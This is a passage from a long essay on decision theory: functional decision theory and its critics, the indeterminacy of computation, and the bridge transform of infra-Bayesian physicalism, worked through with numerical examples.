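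Vladimir Slepnev replaced the mathematical intuition with proofs. In his version, the world is a program that contains the agent's program as a subroutine and returns a utility. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent returns *a*, the world returns *u*", and takes the action with the highest *u* it has found. For the twin dilemma, the world program looks up the payoff for the pair (agent, agent). Assuming that the agent returns "cooperate" fills both places with "cooperate" and gives 3. Assuming "defect" gives 1, so the agent cooperates. No one has to list the places the decision controls, because the world program already calls the agent in both.

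This depends on how the world program is written. If the twin's program computes the same thing in different code, the agent first has to prove that the two programs always agree, and it may not find a proof. A physical theory is harder still, because it describes particles and fields and contains no subroutine calls.

There is also a logical problem, because an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true. An agent that could prove it won't cooperate could then prove that cooperating yields any amount of utility, however low. It might therefore defect because of a vacuous proof that cooperating yields very little. Later proof-based theories include safeguards against this.

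### Functional decision theory

*Functional decision theory* covers the same ground more loosely. It grew out of Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory. Its formula is similar in form to the one for causal decision theory, though Yudkowsky and Soares consider the theory genuinely new. Both theories give the agent a probability distribution *P* and a graph *G* whose arrows show what depends on what. An operation called *do*, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable in the graph to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest alone. In causal decision theory, the agent sets the variable for her physical act. In functional decision theory, she sets the variable for the output of her decision function:

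$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\arg\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}\big(V\mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big)$$

*V* is the utility of the outcome, and *x* is what the agent has observed. The underlined expression names a variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of this same formula. The agent can have such a variable without knowing its value, just as someone can write "the sum of 6288 and 1048" before adding the numbers.

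In Newcomb's problem, the graph has arrows from the function to both the agent's act and the prediction. The table shows what happens if we erase the arrow to the prediction and give the opaque box a fixed probability *q* of being full.

| Arrow from the function to the prediction | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Present | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Absent | $1,000,000 × *q* | $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000 |

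Without that arrow, the formula recommends taking both boxes, as causal decision theory does. An agent using the formula therefore needs a list of every physical event that is an output of her function or depends on one. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) states more generally that the agent's model must represent which variables depend on decision procedures and which decision procedures are correlated with each other.

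Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation behind these arrows *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behavior of both subjunctively depends on that function. Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, even if humans built one and aliens across the universe built the other. If both calculators are also pink, that is a coincidence, because buying a green one here would not have changed the other's colour. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies a calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different.

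Levinstein and Soares (2020) argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that an agent controls her own algorithm. Her twin's is the same algorithm, so they conclude that she controls it too, even though no signal passes between the rooms.

Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph as given. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has worked out how to infer subjunctive dependence in general. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Experiments help only to a limited extent, because we can press different keys on a calculator to see what its display depends on, but we can't make 6288 + 1048 come out differently to see what else in the world would change.

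### The same function on the same input

An agent's function can return different actions for different observations, so the list of events must also include the input. Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes is an example. Suppose the predictor fills the second box if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when both boxes are full. An agent who sees two full boxes sets the variable for her function's output on the input "full". If that output is "take one", the box was probably full all along, and the expected value is $990,010. If it is "take both", the predictor probably left the box empty, and the expected value is $11,000. (Both figures assume the agent takes both boxes when the second is empty.) Functional decision theory therefore recommends taking only the second box, even though the agent can see the million and would get $1,000 more by taking both.

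William MacAskill considers a more extreme case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only after predicting that the agent would take the right box. Functional decision theory recommends the left box because an agent whose function returns "left" almost never finds a bomb there. MacAskill thinks this refutes the theory, since the agent knows exactly what will happen if she takes either box.

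A commenter on the essay pointed out that the answer depends on what the simulated agent saw. If the simulation showed no bomb, the predictor used the function's output on the input "no bomb". The real agent has the input "bomb", so she can go right without changing the prediction. The theory recommends going left, and so burning, only if the simulation also showed a bomb. Abram Demski defends even that recommendation in his reply to MacAskill. He judges a policy by the odds before anyone looks in the boxes, and compares an agent who complains about the bomb to a gambler who has lost a bet at excellent odds.

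### How confident must the agent be?

In most real cases, an agent can't be certain that another process runs her function. Suppose she gives probability *p* to the hypothesis that her twin does. If it doesn't, she expects it to cooperate half the time, whatever she decides. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the expected values are

$$\text{cooperate}: 3p+\tfrac{1}{2}(3+0)(1-p)=1.5+1.5p$$

$$\text{defect}: 1p+\tfrac{1}{2}(5+1)(1-p)=3-2p$$

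Cooperating is better when 1.5 + 1.5*p* is greater than 3 − 2*p*, or when *p* is greater than 3/7 (about 43%). At *p* = 0.3, she expects 1.95 from cooperating and 2.4 from defecting. At *p* = 0.6, she expects 2.4 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting. Her values and the game's rules are the same in both cases, so her choice depends entirely on her belief about what the other machine implements.

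She could try to learn *p* from experience. Suppose *p* starts at 1/5, and she compares her answers to some earlier problems with the twin's. If an unrelated machine would match her half the time, each match doubles the odds that the twin runs her function. One match raises *p* to 1/3, and a second raises it to 1/2, which is enough for her to cooperate.

However, matching answers can't distinguish her function from one that agrees with hers on every problem so far and differs on the next. A simplicity prior would give hers a higher probability if the other needs a longer program. She also can't assign the hypothesis a probability without knowing what it would mean for it to be true.

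### How widely is the function shared?

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed an earlier version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He points out that their agent supposes that functional decision theory gives a different answer, not just that she acts differently. A different answer would affect everyone who ever follows the theory in the same situation.

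In his *Procreation* case, a man wonders whether to have children. He is sure they would make his life miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against children, he might never have been born, so he should have them.

Suppose his life is worth 12 without children and 10 with them, and never existing is worth 0. Let *r* be the probability that his father's choice came from the same function as his own, and suppose his father would otherwise have had a child regardless. Staying childless is then worth 12(1 − *r*) and having children is worth 10, so under the theory he should have children whenever *r* is more than 1/6, even though he already exists and nothing he does can change that.

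The formula offers some protection, because its variable stands for the function's output on one particular distribution, graph and observation. A father with different beliefs would have had different inputs, even if he used the same theory. But if we apply this strictly, almost no two people ever share a function, and the theory no longer covers many of the cases that Yudkowsky and Soares cite in its favor. For example, they argue that an agent who wants to get fit should go to the gym this week because next week's decision will be relevantly similar. But the date and her memories will be different next week, so her input will differ too.

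The *Notes on "Can you control the past"* (2022) suggest a standard between these extremes. For cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player only needs to share the agent's decision algorithm, which is much smaller than her whole mind. Two people with different memories could then share an algorithm if the differences don't affect this choice. This standard seems right for the twin, but it makes Procreation a problem again, because a father and son could also share such an algorithm.

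Schwarz raises the related question of whether an agent who imagines a different answer to the gym problem can hold fixed the theory's answer to another problem, such as one about taxes. If she can't, the theory will sometimes recommend one act because of the advantages of a different act in a different situation. The graph has to specify whether she can, and the formula does not determine the graph.

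He also doubts that anyone can coherently suppose that a mathematical function returns something it doesn't. Any statement follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if the function in fact returns "take one box", supposing that it returns "take both" would let one conclude that the opaque box contains a round square. Slepnev's proofs face a form of the same logical problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason without trouble about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that assumption may be contradictory. This practice is some evidence that a method exists, but it doesn't show what the method is. It is a separate question whether there is a principled way to compare outputs that the function never gives, as opposed to where in the world its outputs occur.

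Schwarz suggests that an agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who cooperates". This supposition isn't impossible, since some possible agents do cooperate. But to work out what her twin would then do, she still has to know whether the twin is the same kind of agent.

### Two calculators and one gate

MacAskill argues that there is no fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm, and therefore no fact about where the arrows belong. In his example, one calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and a second, from a foreign country, shows −7336. The second shows a minus sign exactly when the first would not. If the sign means the same in both countries, the second calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the result. But if a minus sign marks a positive number in the foreign country and its absence marks a negative one, the two calculators run the same algorithm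 and differ only in notation.

MacAskill sees only two physical processes here and considers the choice between the readings arbitrary. The same applies to a predictor's simulation of the agent. She should take one box if its symbols are read in a way that makes it run her algorithm, and both boxes if they are read in a way that doesn't.

This example is weaker than it looks because the second reading uses one sign convention for the keys and another for the display. A plain "5" means a positive number on the keys and a negative number on the display. If one convention has to cover both, the foreign calculator computes the negated sum whichever convention is used. With ordinary signs, 2 and 3 give −5, and with reversed signs, −2 and −3 give 5. A rule against mixing conventions would therefore settle this case, but it would not settle multiplication. An ordinary calculator turns 2 and 3 into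 6, their product, but with all signs reversed it turns −2 and −3 into −6, the negated product.

Logic gates, such as the robot's gate that computes either NOR or NAND, show the same thing more simply. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a gate G whose voltages are either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts). Its output is high only when both inputs are high.

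| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high stands for 1 | If high stands for 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| Function computed | | AND | OR |

Each column uses a single convention for inputs and outputs, and nothing about the gate favors either column. Fresco and colleagues call this the *indeterminacy of computation*. It differs from the claim that a rock runs every program, because we can choose only the labels, not the voltages. The list of physical inputs and outputs is a scientific hypothesis about the gate and can be wrong. Requiring the gate to behave reliably in all circumstances therefore doesn't rule out either column, since G already behaves that way.

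This problem doesn't arise for some functions. A gate that turns low into high and high into low computes negation on both labellings, because exchanging 0 and 1 leaves negation unchanged. Any circuit made only of such gates also computes the same function on both labellings. A decision program would rarely meet this condition, since AND and OR are among the most common operations in any program.

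Indeterminacy can also come from how we group physical states, not only from how we label them, a distinction Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir draw in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*. Suppose a gate has three voltage ranges. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If high stands for 1 and low stands for 0, the gate computes AND when medium also stands for 0, and OR when medium also stands for 1. A rule about polarity would not decide between them, because high stands for 1 in both cases.

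Philosophers have proposed several ways to pick out the one function a physical system computes. Semantic accounts such as Oron Shagrir's use what the system's states represent. Joe Dewhurst instead uses the exact physical inputs and outputs. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions. In functional decision theory, a robot built from relays could then never compute the same decision function as one built from transistors.

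Curtis-Trudel (2022), in *The ~In~Determinacy of Computation*, addresses the worry that a system with several computational descriptions can't have the single one that explanations seem to need. He argues that a system computes a unique function relative to a labelling scheme, which the context supplies. Not everyone accepts that something settles which function a system computes. Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, define computational indeterminacy as when a system potentially computes several functions and there is no fact about which it actually computes.

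### Dependence without a shared algorithm

An agent in the twin dilemma may need only two probabilities instead of that fact: *c*, that the twin cooperates if her function returns "cooperate", and *d*, that the twin cooperates if it returns "defect". Cooperating is then worth 3*c* and defecting is worth 1 + 4*d*. In the example with the 3/7 threshold, the hypothesis of a shared function served only to give these numbers, *c* = (1 + *p*)/2 and *d* = (1 − *p*)/2. If the twin reliably did the opposite of the agent, *c* would be 0 and *d* would be 1. She should then defect and collect 5, although on the obvious reading she and the twin don't run the same function.

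We can treat the calculators the same way. However we read the foreign minus sign, the second display depends on the sum, because different sums produce different displays. Similarly, a predictor's simulation might light a green lamp when the simulated agent takes one box and a red lamp when she takes two. The agent needs to know which lamp leads the predictor to put a million dollars in the box, but not whether green "means" one box. If the predictor is perfect and fills the box on red, she should take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000.

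This also removes much of the trouble with gate G. Suppose a robot has two sensors and cooperates only if both report "yes". It uses G, and high voltage means "yes" at the inputs and "cooperate" at the output. A second robot uses low voltage for both, and its gate has a low output only when both inputs are low. When one input is high and the other is low, the first gate's output is low and the second's is high, but the robots cooperate in exactly the same situations. The sensors and motors on either side of each gate determine which voltages go with which events, and the payoffs depend on those events. Fresco and colleagues recommend a similar step for brains, in which scientists look at what neighboring structures do to show that a group of neurons computes one function rather than another. Researchers have done this for a neuron involved in a locust's escape behavior.

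MacAskill anticipated a reply based on dependence and answered that we can't tell what depends on what without an account of dependence. The objection is fair because *d* is the probability of the twin's action given an output that the function may never return. On one fixed input, the function has one output and the twin performs one action. If we look only at these two facts, a wall clock that happens to show noon is as closely tied to the agent's "cooperate" as the twin is. But if someone changes the payoffs in the input so that the agent defects, the twin defects too, while the clock still shows noon. Dependence therefore requires a match across many inputs, much as Chalmers required a program's rules to hold for all its states.

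MacAskill also worries that some part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm. In the imagined world where the algorithm returns something else, the economy would then change too, for no good reason. The test of varied inputs would rule out an economy that matches the algorithm on only a single run, but not one that matches it on every input, and it is less obvious that the agent should ignore an economy of the second kind. Demski agrees with MacAskill that a successful theory must not have such side effects, and he considers this requirement one of the main obstacles to finding such a theory.

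### Dependence in degrees

Many predictors don't simulate the agent. In another of MacAskill's examples, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor goes only by where the agent comes from. On the natural reading, functional decision theory treats the link between nationality and choice as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this abandons the intuition behind the theory, since the case for taking one box didn't seem to depend on how the predictor works.

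Demski answers that dependence could be partial. Suppose 10% of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale, and the tale is part of why a Scottish agent decides as she does. If her function returned something else, those 10% might also choose differently. If the predictor fills the box whenever most Scots take one box, a shift of 10 percentage points usually won't affect whether it is filled. If the predictor's probability of filling the box equals the share of Scots who take one box, the shift is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000 in expectation, far more than the $1,000 in the other box.

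In general, let *e* be the amount by which taking one box raises the probability that the opaque box is full, when the agent imagines a different output. She should take one box if

$$1{,}000{,}000\,e>1{,}000$$

so *e* only has to exceed 0.1%. For the 99% predictor, it is 98%.

Degrees of dependence also help answer MacAskill's objection that the theory has implausible discontinuities. He imagines a physical process, like the lesion, that influences both the agent's choice and the money in the box, and that gradually becomes more like an agent who makes predictions. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch the recommendation from two boxes to one. If dependence comes in degrees, *e* can rise smoothly from 0 to 98% during this process. The recommendation still changes abruptly at 0.1%, but as Demski notes, any theory that maximizes expected utility switches when one option's value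 overtakes another's. The two options are equally good at the switching point, so the choice between them there makes little difference to expected utility.

The inequality doesn't help anyone measure *e*. Demski's 10% is a supposition about what else would be different if a mathematical function were different, and two reasonable people could disagree about it without either being wrong about Scots or fairy tales. He accepts that, under current theories, agents take both boxes more often than we might like, and he treats the Scottish case as a requirement for a future theory. He also suggests that taking both boxes may be correct when the predictor's method is crude enough.

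### Arrows in the agent's own model

A third reply denies that the arrows have to match anything in the world exactly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the scenarios an agent imagines to notes on scratch paper, and take no position on whether functions exist apart from the things that compute them. Demski proposes treating the relevant counterfactuals as subjective. A Bayesian already accepts that two people can have different priors for the same problem, and perhaps they can also have different graphs. Combined with Curtis-Trudel's view, this would make "same function" a determinate relation within an agent's model, relative to the labels the model uses.

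The indeterminacy of computation then no longer prevents the agent from deciding, since she has a graph and can apply the formula to it. But her graph can still lead to bad decisions. For example, if she draws an arrow from her own function to the lottery numbers, she will buy too many tickets. We can partly test such arrows by checking whether, among many agents in similar situations, those who treat their twins as dependent on them end up with more. A single agent can't use this test to choose a graph before her first decision. Demski also concedes that greater indeterminacy is worse even for someone who is used to subjective priors. He would prefer there to be facts about which computations are running, because he thinks that questions about suffering and about one's place among copies depend on them.

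He adds that rival theories may face the same problem. If a robot plays against an exact simulation of itself, it may find it easier to learn that the two always make the same moves than that they run on separate computers. Causal decision theory requires it to know that they are separate. This shows that causal graphs are also hard to infer for programs, although causal decision theory can use Pearl's methods in many ordinary cases.

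*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) argues that the theory is too underspecified to recommend anything, and repeats the example of the two calculators. It also considers a defense that doesn't appeal to shared functions. An agent in Newcomb's problem can't rule out that she is the predictor's simulation. If she is, her choice physically causes the predictor to fill the box, and even causal decision theory counts that effect. If she cares about what the real agent wins, a probability of about 1 in 1,000 that she is the simulation is enough to justify taking one box.

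The essay replies that she can know she is not the simulation if we stipulate that simulations aren't conscious. A commenter rejected this. In any case, the defense applies only when the predictor simulates the agent, and a predictor may reason about her without doing so. It also requires the agent to know which physical processes could be her, and a theory of which functions they compute was supposed to provide that knowledge.

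*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) suggests attributing the disputed recommendations to a separate consideration, something like cooperation with one's past self, rather than treating them as a theory of rational choice. An agent who takes one box would be keeping a commitment that her earlier self had good reason to make, since the predictor studied that earlier self. Her disposition then causes the prediction in the ordinary way. This explanation is appealing for predictors but works less well for a twin at the other end of the universe. A commitment made last year has no effect on the twin, so the earlier self had no causal reason to commit to cooperating. She had a reason only if she expected the twin to make the same commitment whenever she did, which would require knowing whether some distant arrangement of matter computes what she computes.

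## How can an agent hold beliefs about which computations the world runs?

A robot wondering whether a distant machine runs the same computation as the robot may not know how the machine is built, or what its own program would return for an input it has never received. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) combines both kinds of uncertainty in one belief. It then uses an operation called the *bridge transform* to derive from that belief which programs the world runs. This operation takes the place of a bridge hypothesis. Kosoy has since renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism.

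### Computational universes and physical states

An ordinary Bayesian cannot be uncertain about what a program returns. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a Bayesian knows all the consequences of its beliefs, whereas a real agent could know the exact laws and starting state of its universe and still be unable to work out most of what follows. Kosoy and Appel therefore let the agent be uncertain about the outputs of programs, just as it can be about the weather.

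We start with a finite list *R* of programs and a finite set Σ of possible outputs. A *computational universe* assigns an output to every program on the list, and Γ is the set of all such assignments:

$$\Gamma=\Sigma^{R}$$

If the list contains two programs, A and B, that each return one bit, Γ has four elements, which we can write as 00, 01, 10 and 11, with A's output first. Only one is correct. If A tests whether 1591 is prime, the correct element begins with 0, because 1591 is 43 × 37, but an agent that hasn't run the test has to consider all four.

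Each combination of a program and an input is a separate entry on the list, so the wheeled robot's own program has many entries, one for each history it might have to respond to. One of them is "what the robot's program returns after two dark readings".

Some programs never halt, and no general method can identify all of them. The elements of Γ assign outputs to these programs anyway. Kosoy told Filan that this does no harm, because the agent will never get evidence about the output of a program that doesn't halt.

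Φ is the set of possible physical states, where a "state" usually means an entire history of the universe. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one may describe the world in terms of atoms and another in terms of quantum fields. A complete hypothesis consists of Φ and a joint belief, Θ, about which element of Γ is correct and which element of Φ is actual.

Suppose a phone is about to display the result of the test on 1591. The agent doesn't know what A returns or what the display will show, but it is confident that the two will match. Kosoy calls this connection *entanglement*, which is unrelated to quantum entanglement. The bridge transform uses the entanglement in Θ.

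### Knightian uncertainty

Θ is a set of distributions, so it can represent *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which the agent has no basis for choosing one probability over another. Isaac Levi and Peter Walley developed theories that represent beliefs this way in the 1980s and 1990s. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes their *credal sets*, which are sets of distributions that contain their own limits and every weighted average of their members.

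Suppose the robot knows only that the probability of a door being locked is between 0.2 and 0.6. Trying the door gives a loss of 10 if it is locked and 0 if it isn't, while going around gives a loss of 5. An infra-Bayesian agent judges each option by its worst expected loss over the range of probabilities. Trying the door has a worst expected loss of 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is more than 5, so the robot goes around. A Bayesian who averaged the range to 0.4 would expect a loss of 4 from trying the door, and would try it.

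When Filan asked what an agent would lose by averaging, Kosoy answered that it would lose a guarantee that the set provides. If the true distribution is anywhere in the set, the agent's expected loss will be no higher than the worst case it calculated. Averaging doesn't guarantee this when the true distribution differs from the average. She added that wrong assumptions about one thing can also prevent a Bayesian from learning another. For example, an agent might see one bit a day, with the bits on even days following a pattern. If none of its hypotheses describes the odd days correctly, the evidence from those days can favor a hypothesis that has the wrong pattern for the even days.

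Infra-Bayesian physicalism also allows sets to contain *contributions*, which are like distributions except that their weights may add up to less than 1. This lets an agent suppose something that no distribution in the set makes certain. To suppose that the door is unlocked, the robot keeps only the members of its set that give "locked" no weight. None of the original distributions qualifies, because each gives "locked" a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. But Θ must also contain every contribution obtained by lowering a member's weights. One of these gives 0.8 to "unlocked" and 0 to "locked", so the robot keeps it. If losses are never negative, lowering weights can't increase an expected loss, so the extra members don't affect the robot's original choice about the door.

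For a loss *L* that depends on the computational universe *y* and the physical state *x*, the worst expected loss is

$$\Theta(L)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\sum_{y,x}\theta(y,x)\,L(y,x)$$

If *L* is 1 when some event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the formula gives the event's *upper probability*. The upper probability is 0.6 that the door is locked and 0.8 that it is unlocked. These add up to more than 1, which can't happen with a single distribution.

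### Which facts about programs does the world contain?

If a phone displays the output of program A, the physical state fixes that output but may contain no information about another program, B. Kosoy and Appel represent this with the set α of computational universes that the physical state leaves possible. The correct universe *y* must be in α, since the physical world can't rule out the truth.

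With two one-bit programs, α can be any of the 15 non-empty subsets of Γ. Some examples are:

| α | What the physical world fixes | Status of the programs |
|---|---|---|
| {10} | A returns 1 and B returns 0 | Both realised |
| {10, 11} | A returns 1 | Only A realised |
| {00, 11} | A and B return the same bit | Neither realised, but the two are entangled |
| {01, 10, 11} | At least one program returns 1 | Neither realised, but the two are entangled |
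| {00, 01, 10, 11} | Nothing | Neither realised |

In nine of the 15 subsets, each program is either realised or not, and the subset contains no other information about it. The other six relate the two outputs without fixing both. A list of the programs the world runs would leave out these relations, so Kosoy and Appel use α itself.

A program with more than two outputs can also be partly realised. Suppose the robot received two dark readings last night and has since been taken away, leaving only a tyre track. The track is curved if the robot turned and straight if it went forward or backward. A straight track rules out "turn" but leaves "forward" and "reverse" in α. A curved track leaves only "turn", so it fully realises this run of the program.

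The agent uses the same idea to locate itself. In an example Kosoy gave Filan, an agent will lift its left or right hand after seeing a red room. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent compares how the physical world would be if its program returned "left" for that input with how it would be if the program returned "right". If the two worlds differ, the hypothesis includes a run of the agent's program on the input "red room", which is what it means for the agent to see the room. The agent needs to know its own source code to do this, but programmers have standard techniques for writing programs that can refer to their own text.

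### The bridge transform

The bridge transform takes Θ, a belief about *y* and *x*, and returns a belief about *y*, α and *x*. This new belief, Br(Θ), is also a set of contributions. A contribution ω belongs to it if it meets two conditions. The first is that ω gives weight to a triple (*y*, α, *x*) only if *y* is in α. The second is that for every map *s* from Γ to itself, Θ must contain the contribution ωˢ, where

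$$\omega^{s}(y',x)=\sum_{\substack{(y,\alpha):\; s(y)=y',\\ y'\in\alpha}}\omega(y,\alpha,x)$$

To calculate ωˢ, we replace the computational universe *y* in each triple with *s*(*y*). If the new universe is not in α, we discard that triple's weight, because the change would contradict something the physical world fixes. We then sum the remaining weights over α for each pair of computational universe and physical state. The result must be something the agent already considered possible.

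The map *s* can change the outputs of programs in any way. The condition therefore means that any change to the outputs that preserves the facts in α stays within the agent's original belief. If a change is consistent with α but the agent's belief doesn't allow it in the same physical state, then α has left out a fact that the physical state contains.

When ω puts all its weight on a single triple, the condition allows that triple only if Θ permits every universe in α to occur with *x*, because *s* can send *y* to any other element of Γ. For the straight track, α can be {forward, reverse}, because the agent thinks the track could be straight with either output. α can't include "turn", because a straight track never occurs with that output.

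### A program that returns one bit

Probabilities make the calculation less obvious. Suppose the list contains one program, which returns 0 or 1, and the physical world consists of a lamp that is green or red. The lamp is green with probability 0.8 if the program returns 0, and with probability 0.3 if it returns 1. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output, so it allows any probability from 0 to 1 that the program returns 0.

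The program is not realised when α is {0, 1}. Let *u* be the weight that ω gives to this α, divided into *u*(green) and *u*(red). If *s* changes every output to 0, all of this weight moves to output 0, where Θ allows at most 0.8 for green and 0.2 for red. If *s* changes every output to 1, the limits are 0.3 and 0.7. Both sets of limits apply, so

$$u(\text{green})\le\min(0.8,\,0.3)=0.3,\qquad u(\text{red})\le\min(0.2,\,0.7)=0.2$$

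The upper probability that the program is not realised is therefore at most 0.5. To show that it can reach 0.5, we give the remaining 0.5 to the triple in which the output is 0, α is {0} and the lamp is green. If we leave the outputs alone, the lamp is green with weight 0.8 and red with weight 0.2, as it should be for output 0. If we change every output to 1, the last triple drops out because 1 is not in {0}. This leaves 0.3 for green and 0.2 for red, which are within the limits of 0.3 and 0.7.

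Kosoy and Appel prove a general formula for a single one-bit program. If φ₀ and φ₁ are the distributions over physical states for the two outputs, the upper probability that the program is not realised is

$$1-d(\varphi_0,\varphi_1),\qquad d(\varphi_0,\varphi_1)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{x}\lvert\varphi_0(x)-\varphi_1(x)\rvert$$

The quantity *d* is the *total variation distance*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same state. For the lamp, *d* is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5.

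We can interpret the formula by reproducing the lamp's behavior with a fair coin toss. On heads, the lamp shows the program's output, with green for 0 and red for 1. On tails, it is green with probability 0.6 whatever the output. The lamp is therefore green with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 when the output is 0, and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 when the output is 1. The program has no effect on the lamp half the time, and no other way of dividing the lamp's behavior would make that fraction larger.

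| Green and red if output is 0 | Green and red if output is 1 | Total variation distance | Upper probability of "not realised" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the lamp is the same whatever the program returns, so nothing suggests that the world runs the program. In the last row, the colour reveals the output, so the world certainly runs it. The upper probability that the program *is* realised would be less useful, since it is 1 in every row. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* explains that this is because a more detailed description of the world might always include another process that depends on the program.

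### Why one probability distribution is not enough

Suppose the agent has proved that the program returns 0, so Θ gives no weight to output 1. If ω gave any weight to α = {0, 1}, we could change the output to 1 in that part of ω, and the result would no longer be in Θ. So α can only be {0}, and the program counts as realised even if the physical world is an empty box. Kosoy has remarked that, by this standard, every universe runs 2 + 2.

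This problem remains when a Bayesian agent is unsure of the output. Suppose it gives outputs 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each, and there is only one possible physical state, so nothing physical depends on the program. If ω is a full distribution, it must give each output a weight of 1/2 when we leave the outputs unchanged. If some of the weight on output 1 were unrealised, we could change the output to 0 for that part. This would raise the weight on output 0 above 1/2, which Θ doesn't allow. The same argument applies to output 0, so no full distribution in Br(Θ) can give any weight to "not realised".

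Contributions with weights that add up to less than 1 only partly solve this problem. They can give "not realised" a weight of at most 1/2 in this case, and at most 1/1,024 for a program with 1,024 equally likely outputs. For an agent with complete Knightian uncertainty, the upper probability of "not realised" is 1, because the agent accepts every probability for the output, so changing the output never contradicts its beliefs.

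The bridge transform therefore treats a definite probability for an output as knowledge about the program, even if the agent intended it to express ignorance. For example, about 1 in 14 numbers near a million is prime, so a mathematician might assign a probability of 13/14 that an untested one is not prime. If we put that estimate into Θ as a single distribution, the upper probability that the world isn't running the primality test falls to 1/14, even though nobody has run the test. An agent that uses such estimates needs some way to keep them from counting as facts about the physical world.

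Certainty about one's own program also makes choice impossible. If an agent is certain that it will turn left and then supposes that it turns right, the only contribution left has every weight equal to zero. The expected loss from turning right is then zero, so turning right looks perfect. Kosoy isn't surprised that an agent inside the universe needs Knightian uncertainty, because the agent can't contain a full description of something larger than itself.

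### Mixtures that destroy information

A Bayesian can usually combine two hypotheses by averaging them. Kosoy and Appel give an example in which two hypotheses each imply that a program is realised, but the average of the two does not. The program returns one bit, and the physical world also consists of one bit. The physical bit equals the output under the first hypothesis and is the opposite under the second. The agent is completely uncertain about the output in both cases. Each hypothesis implies that the program is realised because anyone who knew which hypothesis was true could read the output from the physical bit.

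If we mix the hypotheses with equal weights, the physical bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whether the program returns 0 or 1. The two distributions are identical, so we can't infer the program's output from the bit without knowing which hypothesis is true. The upper probability of "not realised" jumps from 0 to 1.

Kosoy and Appel avoid this by applying the transform before mixing. If hypothesis *i* has prior probability ζ(*i*), the agent's overall belief about *y* and α is

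$$\sum_i \zeta(i)\,\mathrm{pr}\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_i)$$

where pr drops the physical state. This order is also necessary because different hypotheses can have different sets Φ, so there may be no common description of physical states to average over. They prove that the formula gives the same answer as first labelling every physical state with the hypothesis it belongs to. The label preserves the code.

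The choice of Φ also affects whether the encrypted program counts as realised after someone destroys its key. If each element of Φ is a complete history, it includes the period when the key existed. The key and the encrypted data together determine the program's output, so the program counts as realised. This agrees with Taylor's view that destroying the key makes no difference. If Φ described only the remaining data, the answer would depend on how much an agent with unlimited computing power could learn from those data, because total variation distance doesn't depend on how hard it is to tell two distributions apart.

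### Why this definition?

Kosoy and Appel justify the definition mainly by its mathematical properties, and were not led to it by the idea of altering outputs freely. Several of these properties are desirable in any theory of realisation. For example, the transform is *idempotent*, meaning that applying it twice adds nothing. If we replace the physical state with α and apply the transform again, we get the same beliefs about which computations are realised. The first application therefore extracts everything that the physical world contains about programs.

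The agent also gets the same result whether it restricts Γ to the universes in which a mathematical fact is true before applying the transform, or restricts the transform's output afterwards. Similarly, if the agent knows that program B always returns the opposite of program A, it can leave B out of Γ and work out B's status from A's at the end.

These properties don't show that the definition is the only reasonable one. Oddly, its second condition ranges over every map from Γ to itself, including maps that ignore the division into programs. With two one-bit programs, there are 4⁴ = 256 such maps, and only 16 of them change each program's output independently of the other's. Another sends 01 to 10 and leaves the other three universes unchanged, which doesn't correspond to any natural way of altering a program.

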